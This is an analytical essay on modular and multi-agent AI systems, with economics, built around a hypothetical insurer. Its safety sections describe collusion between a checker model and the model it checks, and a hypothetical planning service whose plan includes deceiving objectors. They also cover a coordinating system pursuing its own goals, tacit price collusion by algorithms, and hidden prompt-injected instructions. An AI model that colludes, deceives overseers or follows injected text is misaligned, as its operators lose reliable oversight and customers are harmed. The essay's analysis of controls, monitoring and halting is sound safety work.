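The insurer would use its fraud detector connected to a document reader, a cost estimator, a letter writer and a payment system. These components could refuse a valid claim, send a persuasive letter defending the refusal and close the file, although no single component could do all of this. The safety case for narrow AI therefore has to cover combinations as well as single systems.

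### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a large collection of bounded systems could do everything a single general agent could, with less danger. Earlier writers had often imagined superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, as one agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts instead from what AI products do, which is provide services such as translation or image recognition.

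A translation program takes in a text and returns another. Deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would improve its translations, perhaps beyond what any person could manage. But its task ends when it returns the text, so acquiring money or preventing anyone from switching it off wouldn't help with the task. Drexler adds that if developers penalise wasted computing, training should remove abilities that the task doesn't require, just as the designers of a racing car leave out passenger seats. This now looks optimistic, since fine-tuned and pruned models often keep abilities that their tasks no longer require.

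Agents are one kind of product in this picture. A company could sell an agent that drives a car to a chosen address, for example. Drexler argues that nobody needs a general agent to advance the technology, because AI development is also a set of tasks. Someone has to interpret a client's request, propose a design, train the model, test it and monitor it after release. If AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over these too. Progress could then become very fast without any system rewriting itself, because one set of stable programs would build the next. People could also test each product before using it.

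This is also how the collection becomes general. Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with similar tasks close together. A request goes to the nearest tile, and where there is a gap, a development service makes a new tile. Suppose a customer writes to the insurer in Welsh about a water-damaged harp. One service translates the letter and another reads the photographs. If no service can value harps, a development service trains one on auction records. The collection could eventually handle any task, hence the name "comprehensive AI services", although each service would do only its own job.

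Drexler revisited the report after GPT-4 appeared. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt one model to many focused roles. He found the safety implications less reassuring, because a language model can play the part of a dangerous agent if prompted to, and general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought. He still considered one powerful agent riskier than an equally capable organisation of task-focused ones, and he expected the main threat to come from people who use AI irresponsibly or maliciously.

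The revision weakens the 2019 argument that a service could be safe because it lacked other abilities. A service built on a general-purpose model has those abilities and is narrow only in what it is permitted to do.

### Whether services would stay bounded

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the idea with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

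Ngo expects services that need the same skills to merge. A service that reads insurance policies and one that reads employment contracts both have to reason about legal wording, so it may be more efficient to build one system that does both and quickly learns new tasks. After enough mergers, the result would be the general system that Drexler hoped would be unnecessary. The shift to general-purpose models has borne out Ngo's prediction.

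Companies may also remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategy or another's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive. It might then combine the systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value, a goal with no natural end. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and, according to Ngo, considers it a more relevant threat than the others.

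Ngo's most serious objection concerns the system that combines the services. Ordinary software is enough for the insurer's fixed sequence of steps, but a system that combined thousands of services for unfamiliar tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow a plan for months. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build this system from bounded services too. The dispute would then be about whether such a system could compete, which depends partly on how well its work divides into parts.

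Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, takes a position between the two in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects services to arrive before a general agent, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computation. But once someone can build a single general system, he expects it to do better at most tasks, as networks trained as a whole had already done in vision and language. He also doubts that the way a service is trained settles what it will do later, because a system with an external memory might learn or make plans while in use.

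In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai asks about a service whose bounded task is to write plans. Someone asks it for a plan to cure cancer. It returns the plan and stops, as a service should, but the plan would cause human extinction and includes steps for deceiving anyone who might object. Shah replies that the danger is now in a document, where people can find it more easily than inside a network. Dai worries about a developer in a hurry who skips the human review and has the service write plans for machines to carry out directly. The limits on the planning service would then give little protection, because safety depended on that review.

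Even so, Ngo thinks that superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a single agent with unlimited goals. Ngo is unsure whether such a system would last, since unified agents might eventually overtake it.

### General ability spread across a network

Drexler calls the case that a network of services might act as one agent, even if nobody designed it to, "extraordinarily weak". Two services can compete for a job, or one can propose a plan and another criticize it. A user can consult either of them separately, which isn't possible with a single mind. There is also no standard way to combine the goals of many agents into one shared goal.

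Drexler accepts that a whole network can have tendencies that no member intends. The world economy, for example, keeps acquiring resources and improving its technology, although nobody directs it. He compares these tendencies to tropisms, such as a plant's growth towards light, and considers it misleading to call them a will. But he warns that linked services could develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and says researchers need to study the conditions for avoiding it.

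A network could become generally capable whether or not it acted like an agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this "patchwork AGI", meaning a group of agents that can together do all the tasks people routinely do, though no single member can do them all. Their example is a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse the trend. This shows how agents can combine their skills, but it is a modest example because a single general-purpose model with the same tools could write the report.

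Their argument about detection is stronger. Developers usually test one model at a time, but a patchwork might have no developer and no release date. It could also appear suddenly if someone added a better coordinator to a network whose members already had the necessary skills. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusual amounts of information.

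Other researchers have taken up the idea, though nobody has yet demonstrated a patchwork AGI. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, calls for monitoring networks as well as single agents for general ability. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) describes a design in which agents on people's own devices find each other and cooperate without a central platform. Those agents are already general-purpose, so the design is not evidence that narrow ones would be enough. Single models have improved greatly since Tomašev and colleagues wrote, which makes it less likely that a network of weaker agents will reach general ability first.

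Nor does a network need general ability to be dangerous, since people can combine separately harmless systems to do harm.

### Collusion

When an insurer uses one model to check another, the check is worthless if the two collude against the insurer. Drexler argues that designers can make such collusion difficult and lists the conditions that make it easier or harder.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
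|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| The scheme works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins the scheme |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposing aims |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden |
| All participants know these facts | Participants lack much of this knowledge |

The right-hand column is mostly good practice anyway. An insurer could have several models propose a settlement and several others check for faults, so that any one of the checkers could expose a bad proposal. The insurer could also give each model only the information that model needs and erase its memory after every claim. A program that never changes and remembers nothing can't negotiate an arrangement or adjust to a partner's behaviour.

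Pricing is harder to protect. An insurer can stop its internal checkers from reading each other's verdicts, but it can't show prices to customers while hiding them from rivals. Tomašev and colleagues cite research by Calvano and others showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without exchanging messages. Setting a price is a very narrow task, so keeping a system narrow doesn't prevent this. A market with few sellers also meets several of the conditions in the left-hand column, since the sellers repeatedly set prices where their rivals can see them.

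Someone outside the firms therefore has to look for collusion. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for suspicious patterns, such as supposedly independent agents fixing prices or money moving in a circle. They also propose that agents put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and forfeit it if they act maliciously.

### Errors along a chain

Components can also fail together with no ill intent at all. If a job has n steps, all of them necessary, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

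chance that the whole job succeeds = pⁿ

| Success rate per step | 4 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 81% | 36% | 0.6% |

A chain of 20 components that are each right 95% of the time would fail on nearly two jobs out of three. For the chain to succeed 99% of the time, each component could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

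Real chains can do better than this. Some mistakes are harmless, such as a misspelt street name that no later step uses. Failures also tend to cluster, because a badly photographed invoice may cause errors at several steps. If a few claims account for most of the failures, more claims get through without any.

Checks between steps can make a modular system much more reliable. Suppose each step is right 95% of the time, and a check catches and corrects four out of five errors. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that 20 steps all succeed rises from 36% to 82%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit when comparing ways of organising agents under equal computing budgets. Errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked independently without checks, but 4.4 times when a coordinating agent checked their work before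 combining it. That coordinator is an early, simple version of the overseer that worries Ngo, so a component that reduces ordinary errors may also concentrate control.

Voting is another kind of check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used a separate call to a small language model for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position.

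For every move, the system kept asking for answers until one was ahead of all the others by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one tempting wrong answer, then

chance that the vote is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

With p at 95% and k at 3, the vote is right 99.985% of the time. A chain of 20 such votes succeeds 99.7% of the time, compared with 36% without voting. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of votes per step stays manageable even in very long jobs. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and completed the whole puzzle without an error.

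The puzzle suits this method unusually well because each move has one correct answer, software can tell whether two answers match, and the researchers supplied the strategy. An insurer could use the same kind of vote to determine the total of an invoice, but using it to decide whether a letter was fair would be much harder.

### Errors that components share

Voting also relies on the answers being wrong in different places. Suppose 2% of steps contain something that always misleads the model, such as an abbreviation it misreads. Every vote on those steps will give the same wrong answer. Even if voting removes every other error, a chain of 20 steps will succeed only 67% of the time, and more votes won't help.

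Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of this problem. If errors had been independent, they would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two moves. They found many more such moves when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the number, apparently because they were a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

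Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, those from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when from different companies.

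Shared errors matter in any system where one model checks another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Other studies support this, with some qualifications. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of this is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, got the same 6 of 46 difficult questions wrong, and they often gave their shared wrong answers confidently. The sample is small, and some of the questions may have been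 faulty. Flawed questions and tempting wrong answers could also explain some of the agreement in the larger study, but an insurer's paperwork will contain both too.

An insurer that buys four components from four suppliers may therefore have less variety than it thinks, because all four suppliers could have fine-tuned the same open model. The insurer should ask each supplier which model it used. It should also add checks that don't rely on a language model. If a smudged digit causes the document reader to misread the total on an invoice, a second language model might make the same mistake, but a few lines of ordinary software could add up the items and detect that the sum doesn't match the total the reader reported.

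### What has to be assured for the whole

Testing each component separately leaves out the connections between them. The insurer also has to run complete claims through the whole system, including deliberately awkward ones, and do so again whenever it replaces a component. A better fraud detector might still make the system worse, for instance if it shares a base model with the component that checks it.

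Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent register a role, such as data analyst, and that the surrounding software allow only the actions that go with that role. The fraud detector could then read claims but not pay them. But permissions have to be checked along every path, because a letter writer that can't make payments itself may still be able to make them by sending requests to a component that can. The researchers therefore suggest putting a monitored gateway between groups of agents, so that an agent that runs code can't directly call one that holds private data.

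The information that passes between components needs limits too. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or a database entry, and an agent that reads them may follow them. Passing on only a few fixed fields, such as dates and amounts, leaves much less room for such instructions and makes collusion harder. But a component with little information may be unable to notice an earlier mistake, so the insurer has to decide field by field what each component receives.

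When something goes wrong, each supplier can blame another. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have an identity tied to a legal owner, and a log that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trace a harmful result to the decision that caused it. A log helps the insurer recover its losses from the supplier of a faulty document reader, but the customer still needs to know whom to call. One person at the insurer should be responsible for the outcome of the whole process, including errors that no single component caused.

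Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the system. Switching off one agent may not stop the jobs it has already passed to others, so Tomašev and colleagues call for software that tracks all delegated work. They also propose circuit breakers, which automatically slow or halt agents when activity becomes abnormal, and a safe restart procedure. For the insurer, a halt would have to cover queued payments and letters, and enough staff would have to know how to process claims by hand until the system restarts.

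Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because outsiders can observe and regulate what passes between the agents. That is plausible where one organisation controls the connections, as an insurer does with its own components. In an open network of agents running on people's own devices, no single organisation could enforce the permissions or order a halt.

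## What a specialist component costs and saves

An insurer that divides claims handling among several components has to build or buy each one, run it and keep it up to date. If a general-purpose model can read an invoice for a cent, a specialist saves less than a cent per invoice. Whether those savings cover the specialist's costs depends largely on the number of calls, where a call is one request to a model and its reply.

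### NVIDIA's case for small models

The best-known argument that specialists are cheaper is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, by Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They argue that small models are good enough for most of the calls agents make. They count a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

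They start by observing that an agent uses very little of a general-purpose model's ability. Its developers write long prompts that confine the model to a few repetitive jobs, such as interpreting a command or returning data in the exact format that other software expects. A small model fine-tuned on one of these jobs and one format should manage it too. An agent can also send different calls to different models, so its developers could keep a large model for conversation and difficult planning and use small ones for everything else.

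Belcak and colleagues estimate that delay, energy use and the number of arithmetic operations are 10 to 30 times lower when serving a model with 7 billion parameters than when serving one with 70 to 175 billion. These affect the price a customer pays but don't determine it. Size is also an imperfect guide to running costs, because a large mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token.

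They propose a six-step procedure for replacing a large model inside an existing agent:

1. Record the agent's calls to the model, apart from direct conversation with users.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal or confidential data.
3. Use a clustering program to group similar calls into recurring tasks.
4. Choose one or more candidate small models for each task.
5. Fine-tune them on the examples for that task, in some cases by distillation from the large model.
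6. Retrain the small models and the router periodically as usage changes.

An insurer might find in step three that most of its model calls extract dates and amounts from invoices, and build a specialist component for only those calls.

This position paper estimates what share of the model calls in three open-source agents could be handled by specialised small models. It puts the share at 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. These estimates come from looking at what the agents do, not from replacing any models. NVIDIA has a commercial interest because it sells the hardware that companies would need to run their own models, and the paper cites several NVIDIA models and products in support. NVIDIA also sells chips to the developers of large models, so it profits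 from either approach. The paper states that the views are the authors' own.

Belcak and colleagues call small models "necessarily more economical", but they also concede two objections that make this doubtful. A general-purpose model serves many customers at once, which keeps its hardware busy, while a specialist's hardware may sit idle. A company that runs its own models also has to set up the equipment and pay skilled staff to maintain it, and cost comparisons often omit these expenses. Belcak and colleagues reply that scheduling software is improving and set-up costs are falling, but they accept that whether small models are cheaper varies from case to case.

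Idle hardware can easily cancel a thirtyfold advantage. For a company that rents or owns its hardware,

cost per call = hourly cost of the hardware ÷ calls served per hour

Suppose a server costs $2 an hour and can handle 10,000 calls in that time. At full capacity, each call costs $0.0002. An insurer that makes only 100 calls an hour pays $0.02 per call, more than a call to many general models costs.

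### How many calls it takes to break even

A specialist has paid for itself when its accumulated savings equal the cost of creating it:

break-even calls = F ÷ (g − s − eL)

F is the fixed cost of collecting data, training and testing. A call costs g with the general model and s with the specialist. The specialist makes e more errors per call than the general model, and each error costs L to fix.

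In an invented example, an insurer spends $20,000 on a specialist model that costs $0.001 per call, compared with $0.010 for the general model. The specialist makes one more error per hundred calls than the general model, and each error costs $0.50 in clerk time to correct. The specialist is $0.009 cheaper per call, but correcting its extra errors costs an average of $0.005 per call, so the net saving is $0.004. The insurer breaks even after 5 million calls, compared with about 2.2 million if the specialist made no extra errors.

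An insurer with 20,000 claims a month and one call per claim would take almost 21 years to make 5 million calls. At a million calls a month, it would take five months. If retraining costs $5,000 a year, the savings from the first 1.25 million calls each year pay for it.

The result is very sensitive to errors. The specialist never pays for itself if it makes 1.8 extra errors per hundred calls, or one extra error per hundred if each costs $0.90 or more.

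A specialist can also save money by making fewer errors. Suppose a fraud detector makes one fewer error per thousand claims than the general model, and the average error costs the insurer $500. The greater accuracy would save $0.50 per claim, over fifty times the difference in price, and the detector would recover its $20,000 cost after about 39,000 claims. When errors are expensive, a small difference in accuracy can matter far more than the price of tokens.

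### Trying the specialist first

A company doesn't have to choose one model for every case. It can give each case to the specialist and pass on only those that the specialist can't handle, an arrangement called a cascade. The average cost is

cost per case = s + q × g

where q is the share of cases passed on. The company pays for the specialist every time, and for the general model as well when a case moves on. At the invented prices, passing on 30% of cases costs $0.001 + 0.3 × $0.010, or $0.004 per case, a saving of 60%.

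The cascade costs less than using the general model for everything only if q, the share of cases passed on, is below 1 − s ÷ g, which here is 90%. If the specialist were half the price of the general model instead of a tenth, the limit would be 50%.

The specialist can also pass on too few cases. If it gives a confident wrong answer and nothing detects the error, the case never reaches the model that would have got it right. With 30% of cases passed on, the saving is $0.006 per case. If each such mistake costs $0.50, 1.2 mistakes per hundred cases would cancel that saving. The cost of the check that decides which cases to pass on also has to be subtracted from the $0.006.

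In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) recorded a small model and a large one working separately on 466 real programming problems. They used the recordings to simulate a cascade, which tries the small model first and restarts the task on the large one if the small model fails or runs out of time. With a two-hour limit, the cascade used 16.4% less processor time than the large model alone, and 33.5% less on easy tasks. However, the average task took 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6, a delay that is acceptable for overnight work but not when a customer is waiting.

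They also simulated a router that decides in advance which model gets each task. A perfect router saved 17.9%, barely more than the cascade, and one that was always wrong cost 1.5% more than using the large model throughout. That penalty would probably be larger if more tasks were hard, since only 38 of the 466 were.

Zhou and colleagues report that the cascade solved at least as many tasks as the large model, but their method almost guaranteed this. The cascade sent a task to the large model whenever the small model's program failed the benchmark's own tests, so it had a perfect check for wrong answers. An insurer has no such check for a claims letter. Both models were also general-purpose, so the experiment measures the savings from trying a cheaper model first, but not the cost or benefit of training a specialist.

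### Measured savings

The closest test of NVIDIA's procedure is *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a working home automation system. People control lights, locks and heating by typing requests. The system makes five kinds of model call. Three are short decisions, such as whether a request is a command and which device it refers to. The other two plan an automation and write the code for it.

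In a live test, one configuration sent every call to Claude Sonnet 5, while another sent it only the planning and coding calls and used models on a local machine for the rest. Both handled 39 of 43 requests correctly, leaving out three cases affected by limitations elsewhere in the system. The second configuration spent $0.70 on the hosted model, 28% of the $2.47 spent by the first. With everything running locally, the system handled only 35 requests correctly.

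In the researchers' larger benchmark, 81% of spending on the hosted model went to the easy job of matching requests with devices, because each call included a list of every device in the building, averaging about 28,000 tokens. A local model with 12 billion parameters got 95.7% of these calls right, compared with 99.1% for Sonnet 5. But some smaller models were unsafe. One tried to operate a device in 87.2% of cases where the requested device did not exist, an error that could unlock the wrong door.

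The 28% figure excludes the cost of electricity and of the local machine, a high-end NVIDIA computer supplied through an NVIDIA grant. The saving was about 3.8 cents per request. If such a machine cost $4,000, its owner would need roughly 104,000 requests to recover the price, or nearly six years at 50 requests a day. A household would do better with a cheaper hosted model. In the benchmark, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for everything cost a quarter as much as using Sonnet 5, although accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.6%.

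The local models were ordinary versions of Qwen and Gemma, not specialists, so this test is better evidence for matching the model to the call than for fine-tuning. The same is true of a banking experiment in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026), which adapted the instructions to each model's weaknesses and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The 7% excludes developers' time, which is a large part of F, and the method requires some way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

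The main alternative to a specialist is often a cheap general model. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) compares models at classifying political texts. For the same 16,425 classifications, GPT-5.4 nano cost about $4 and GPT-5.5 would have cost about $71. Their average scores were 0.632 and 0.660, where 1 is perfect. A specialist could save up to $0.0043 per call if it replaced GPT-5.5, but only up to $0.00024 if it replaced GPT-5.4 nano. Even if it cost nothing to run, a specialist that replaced GPT-5.4 nano would need about 82 million calls to recover $20,000, unless it was also more accurate.

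In *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, Sharma and Mehta (2025) recommend judging systems by cost per successful task. This is a sensible measure because it divides total cost, including the cost of failed attempts, by the number of successes. They write that small models typically reduce it by a factor of 10 to 30, but they note in their results table that the values are representative and that readers should fill in their own measurements. They also count a task as successful if the output has the right format and the resulting action runs without an error, so a fraud detector that gave every claim a correctly formatted score of zero would count as successful every time.

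### What companies report

The most detailed company example is AT&T, an American telecoms company that used models from Anthropic and OpenAI for customer service, transcribing calls and programming. This year it began moving work to open models, which it can download and modify. The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* reports that open models made up 20% of AT&T's AI use by May and have since reached 40%. Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data and AI officer, said the company was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year.

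Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026) reports that AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and fine-tunes open models on its own data. If AT&T moved 40% of its tokens to its own models and saved ten cents per million, it would save $1,800 a day and recover $20,000 in about 11 days. But Markus's 80% is a company's own figure, and it doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of switching to cheaper general models.

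The wider adoption figures have the same ambiguity because they count every open model, specialist or not. According to Infostart, open models processed 56% of the tokens in August on Vercel's gateway, a service that gives developers access to many models, up from 7% in December. On OpenRouter, a similar service, their share of American use rose from 10% to 58% in a year. Most people use these services because they want to switch between models, so the figures overstate how far businesses in general have moved to open models.

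Suppliers naturally make stronger claims. Hyther Nizam, who runs the software company Zoho in the Middle East and Africa, told Khaleej Times in *Why smaller AI models are gaining ground in enterprise software* (2026) that specialised models can often run on ordinary processors instead of expensive graphics chips. He also recommends using conventional software for routine work where possible. Business Standard reports a tenfold saving from small models trained on company data, but it attributes the figure to unnamed experts and gives no measurements.

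Chenyu Zhao of Fireworks AI, which hosts and adapts open models, recommends launching a product on an expensive general model to reduce technical risk. He told a conference covered by Inc. Russia that adapting a cheaper model becomes worthwhile once the product has 10,000 to 100,000 users, when the monthly bill may reach $10,000 to $100,000. This fits the break-even formula, since a specialist that cut a $10,000 monthly bill by 90% without extra errors would recover a $20,000 upfront cost in just over two months. Zhao also warns that errors and repeated requests can cancel the savings on tokens.

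Outsourcing the hosting reduces the need for staff but adds security risks. In the autumn, Fireworks disclosed two incidents in which attackers accessed customers' data, including data from Notion and Uber.

Investors are betting that demand will grow. Fireworks reported in July that its revenue had passed $1 billion a year, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion. In September NVIDIA announced it was buying Hugging Face, a library of open models, for $12.9 billion. These sums are evidence of demand and investors' expectations, but a customer can spend heavily on adapting models without saving money.

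### When the general model gets cheaper

The break-even formula treats the general model's price as fixed, but prices fell sharply in 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small general-purpose model, on June 26 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Five weeks later it cut both prices by 80%. In September it released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50.

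The table applies these prices and the November prices in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) to a 2,000-token invoice and a 200-token reply. The last column assumes that a specialist costs $20,000 to build and $1 per thousand invoices to run, and that it is as accurate as the general model.

| General model | Cost of 1,000 invoices | Invoices needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $24.00 | 0.87 million |
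| GPT-6.2 Sol | $6.00 | 4 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, June price | $3.20 | 9.1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, price from July 30 | $0.64 | Never |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.30 | Never |

If an insurer had begun building this specialist in June to replace Luna, the project would have stopped being justified before August. Reasoning tokens would raise the cost of the general models, especially Fable, which always reasons before it replies. But customers who can wait may pay less, because Anthropic charges half price for Fable requests submitted in batches.

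The same price changes affect the choice between renting a model and buying hardware. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that a small open model on a $2,000 graphics card would pay for itself in 0.4 to 3 months if it replaced one of the leading commercial models of the time. The estimate assumes 95 million tokens a month, which is the card's output at full speed for eight hours a day over 22 working days. That many tokens now cost $47.50 at GPT-6 Luna's output price, so the card would take about three and a half years to pay for itself, not counting electricity and staff.

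Estimates of the long-term trend vary widely. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. According to Pplware's account of the report, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the decline slows from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score to 32% a quarter two years later. Even at the slower rate, the cost falls nearly fivefold a year, though only a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model would get the full benefit.

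Prices may fall more slowly for routine work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) grouped models by their scores on a hard science exam. The price of reaching the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Similarly, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices for the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years. Both studies ended before Luna's price cuts.

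In the invented example with extra errors, the specialist saves money only while the general model costs more than $0.006 per call. Starting from $0.010, the price would reach that level in about a year if it fell 1.7-fold annually, but in about ten weeks if it fell 13-fold annually. To recover $20,000 in that time, the insurer would have to make roughly 950,000 calls a month in the first case and 4.6 million in the second. These figures assume that the specialist's running costs stay the same.

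Woolf reports that total spending on Vercel's gateway rose even though the average token cost 43.3% as much as in April. Gartner (2026) expects that providers won't pass on all their savings to business customers, and estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. An agent that makes hundreds of calls for each claim could therefore reach the break-even volume much sooner than a simple document reader.

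A specialist's owner can also reuse the cleaned examples and tests from the first project to fine-tune a better open model later, at a lower fixed cost. So it makes sense for the insurer to start with a cheap general model, record its calls and correct its mistakes. The insurer will then have much of the material it needs to train a specialist if the volume grows or the same errors recur, and will have lost little if the price falls again first.

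## When separate components beat one integrated model

A separate component can be worth having even if it saves nothing per call, because the insurer can replace it without changing the rest of the system. If a better fraud detector comes out in March and a better document reader in June, the insurer can adopt each when it appears. With one integrated model, the insurer has to accept or reject each new version as a whole, including anything that got worse. Economists have calculated the value of this freedom, originally for computer hardware, but their assumptions fit some AI tasks much better than others.

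### Modules and design rules

The parts of a modular system still affect each other. In 1962 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described many complex systems as nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts form groups, with strong effects inside each group and weak ones between groups. Ethiraj and Levinthal recount in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (2004) that the business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark later built their definition of a module on this idea. A hospital's surgeons and anaesthetists belong in one module because they have to coordinate from second to second. The operating theatre and the kitchen can be separate modules because they mainly need to agree on which patients must not eat.

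Such a division works only if somebody writes down what each part may assume about the others. Baldwin and Clark call these assumptions design rules. The Innovation Show, a podcast that interviewed them, describes design rules as explicit constraints that let people who weren't involved in the original design build compatible parts. For example, the rules for a wall socket specify the voltage and the shape of the plug, and a kettle manufacturer can decide everything else about the kettle.

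### What makes an AI component interchangeable

A component is interchangeable if one from another supplier can replace it without anyone redesigning the rest of the system. This requires a stable interface, a clear statement of how the component behaves, and performance that doesn't degrade after the replacement.

The interface is the easiest of these to check. Suppose the insurer's fraud detector takes a record with fixed fields and returns a number between 0 and 1. Any detector with the same input and output formats will fit, but its scores may mean something different. Perhaps 60% of the claims that the old detector scores at 0.8 are fraudulent, compared with 30% for the new one. If the insurer's software sends every claim above 0.8 to an investigator, the swap could put many more honest customers under investigation without causing an error message. The supplier therefore has to state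 what a score means, which kinds of claim it tested the detector on, and what the detector does when a field is empty.

To check whether the system still performs as well after a component is replaced, the insurer can run a few thousand past claims through it with the old component and then the new one, and compare the final decisions. It might find that the old document reader always left out sales tax and that the cost estimator had learned to add it back. If the new reader includes the tax, the estimator would add it a second time, even though both components meet their specifications.

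Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, compare an interface to a contract, because people on either side can rely on agreed inputs and outputs without knowing how the other side works. They also cite the software engineer Joel Spolsky's rule that every such arrangement leaks to some degree, so somebody eventually has to understand the hidden part to explain a failure like the sales tax error.

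### Adapters, experts, whole models and tools

With adapters, the small added sets of parameters used in fine-tuning, one base model can serve dozens of tasks, and the insurer can swap one letter-writing adapter for a better one in moments. But an adapter is a set of corrections to the numbers in one particular network, so on a different base model it will usually either not fit or make the output worse. If the insurer changes the base model, it has to train all of its adapters again.

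FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, applies a similar idea to larger parts. Several organisations start from the same public model, and each trains an additional expert on its own private data alongside a frozen copy of that model. Each expert thus learns to work with the shared model, and the institute can then combine the experts into one network without any organisation handing over its data. It can also remove an expert later if its owner withdraws. An expert trained from a different starting model would not work in the network.

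The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model usually fail the test altogether. The network chooses experts separately for each token, so reading one invoice may involve most of them. Each expert receives a list of numbers from the layer below and passes another list to the layer above. Because the developer trained all the layers together, those numbers have no fixed meaning outside that network. Nobody can state in advance what expert 37 in layer 12 is for, so another supplier would have no specification for building a substitute. Jha could delete half of the experts from one such model with little harm to its programming ability, but replacing an expert with another supplier's is much harder than deleting it.

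Whole models behind an API exchange text and images, which any supplier's model can handle. Many suppliers accept requests in nearly the same format, so a programmer may be able to switch by editing a few lines. Keeping the behaviour the same is harder. A prompt that took weeks to tune for one model may work badly with another, and the new model may write "about $1,900" where the software needs a bare number. The supplier can also update or withdraw the model behind an API, forcing a change on the insurer.

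Tools come closest to being fully interchangeable. A tax calculator takes an amount and an address and returns the tax, and any program that gets the answer right can replace it.

How easily people can swap a component depends largely on the data that passes through its interface. Suppliers can write a specification for text, scores and amounts, but not for numbers that only one trained network can use.

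### The value of keeping only the improvements

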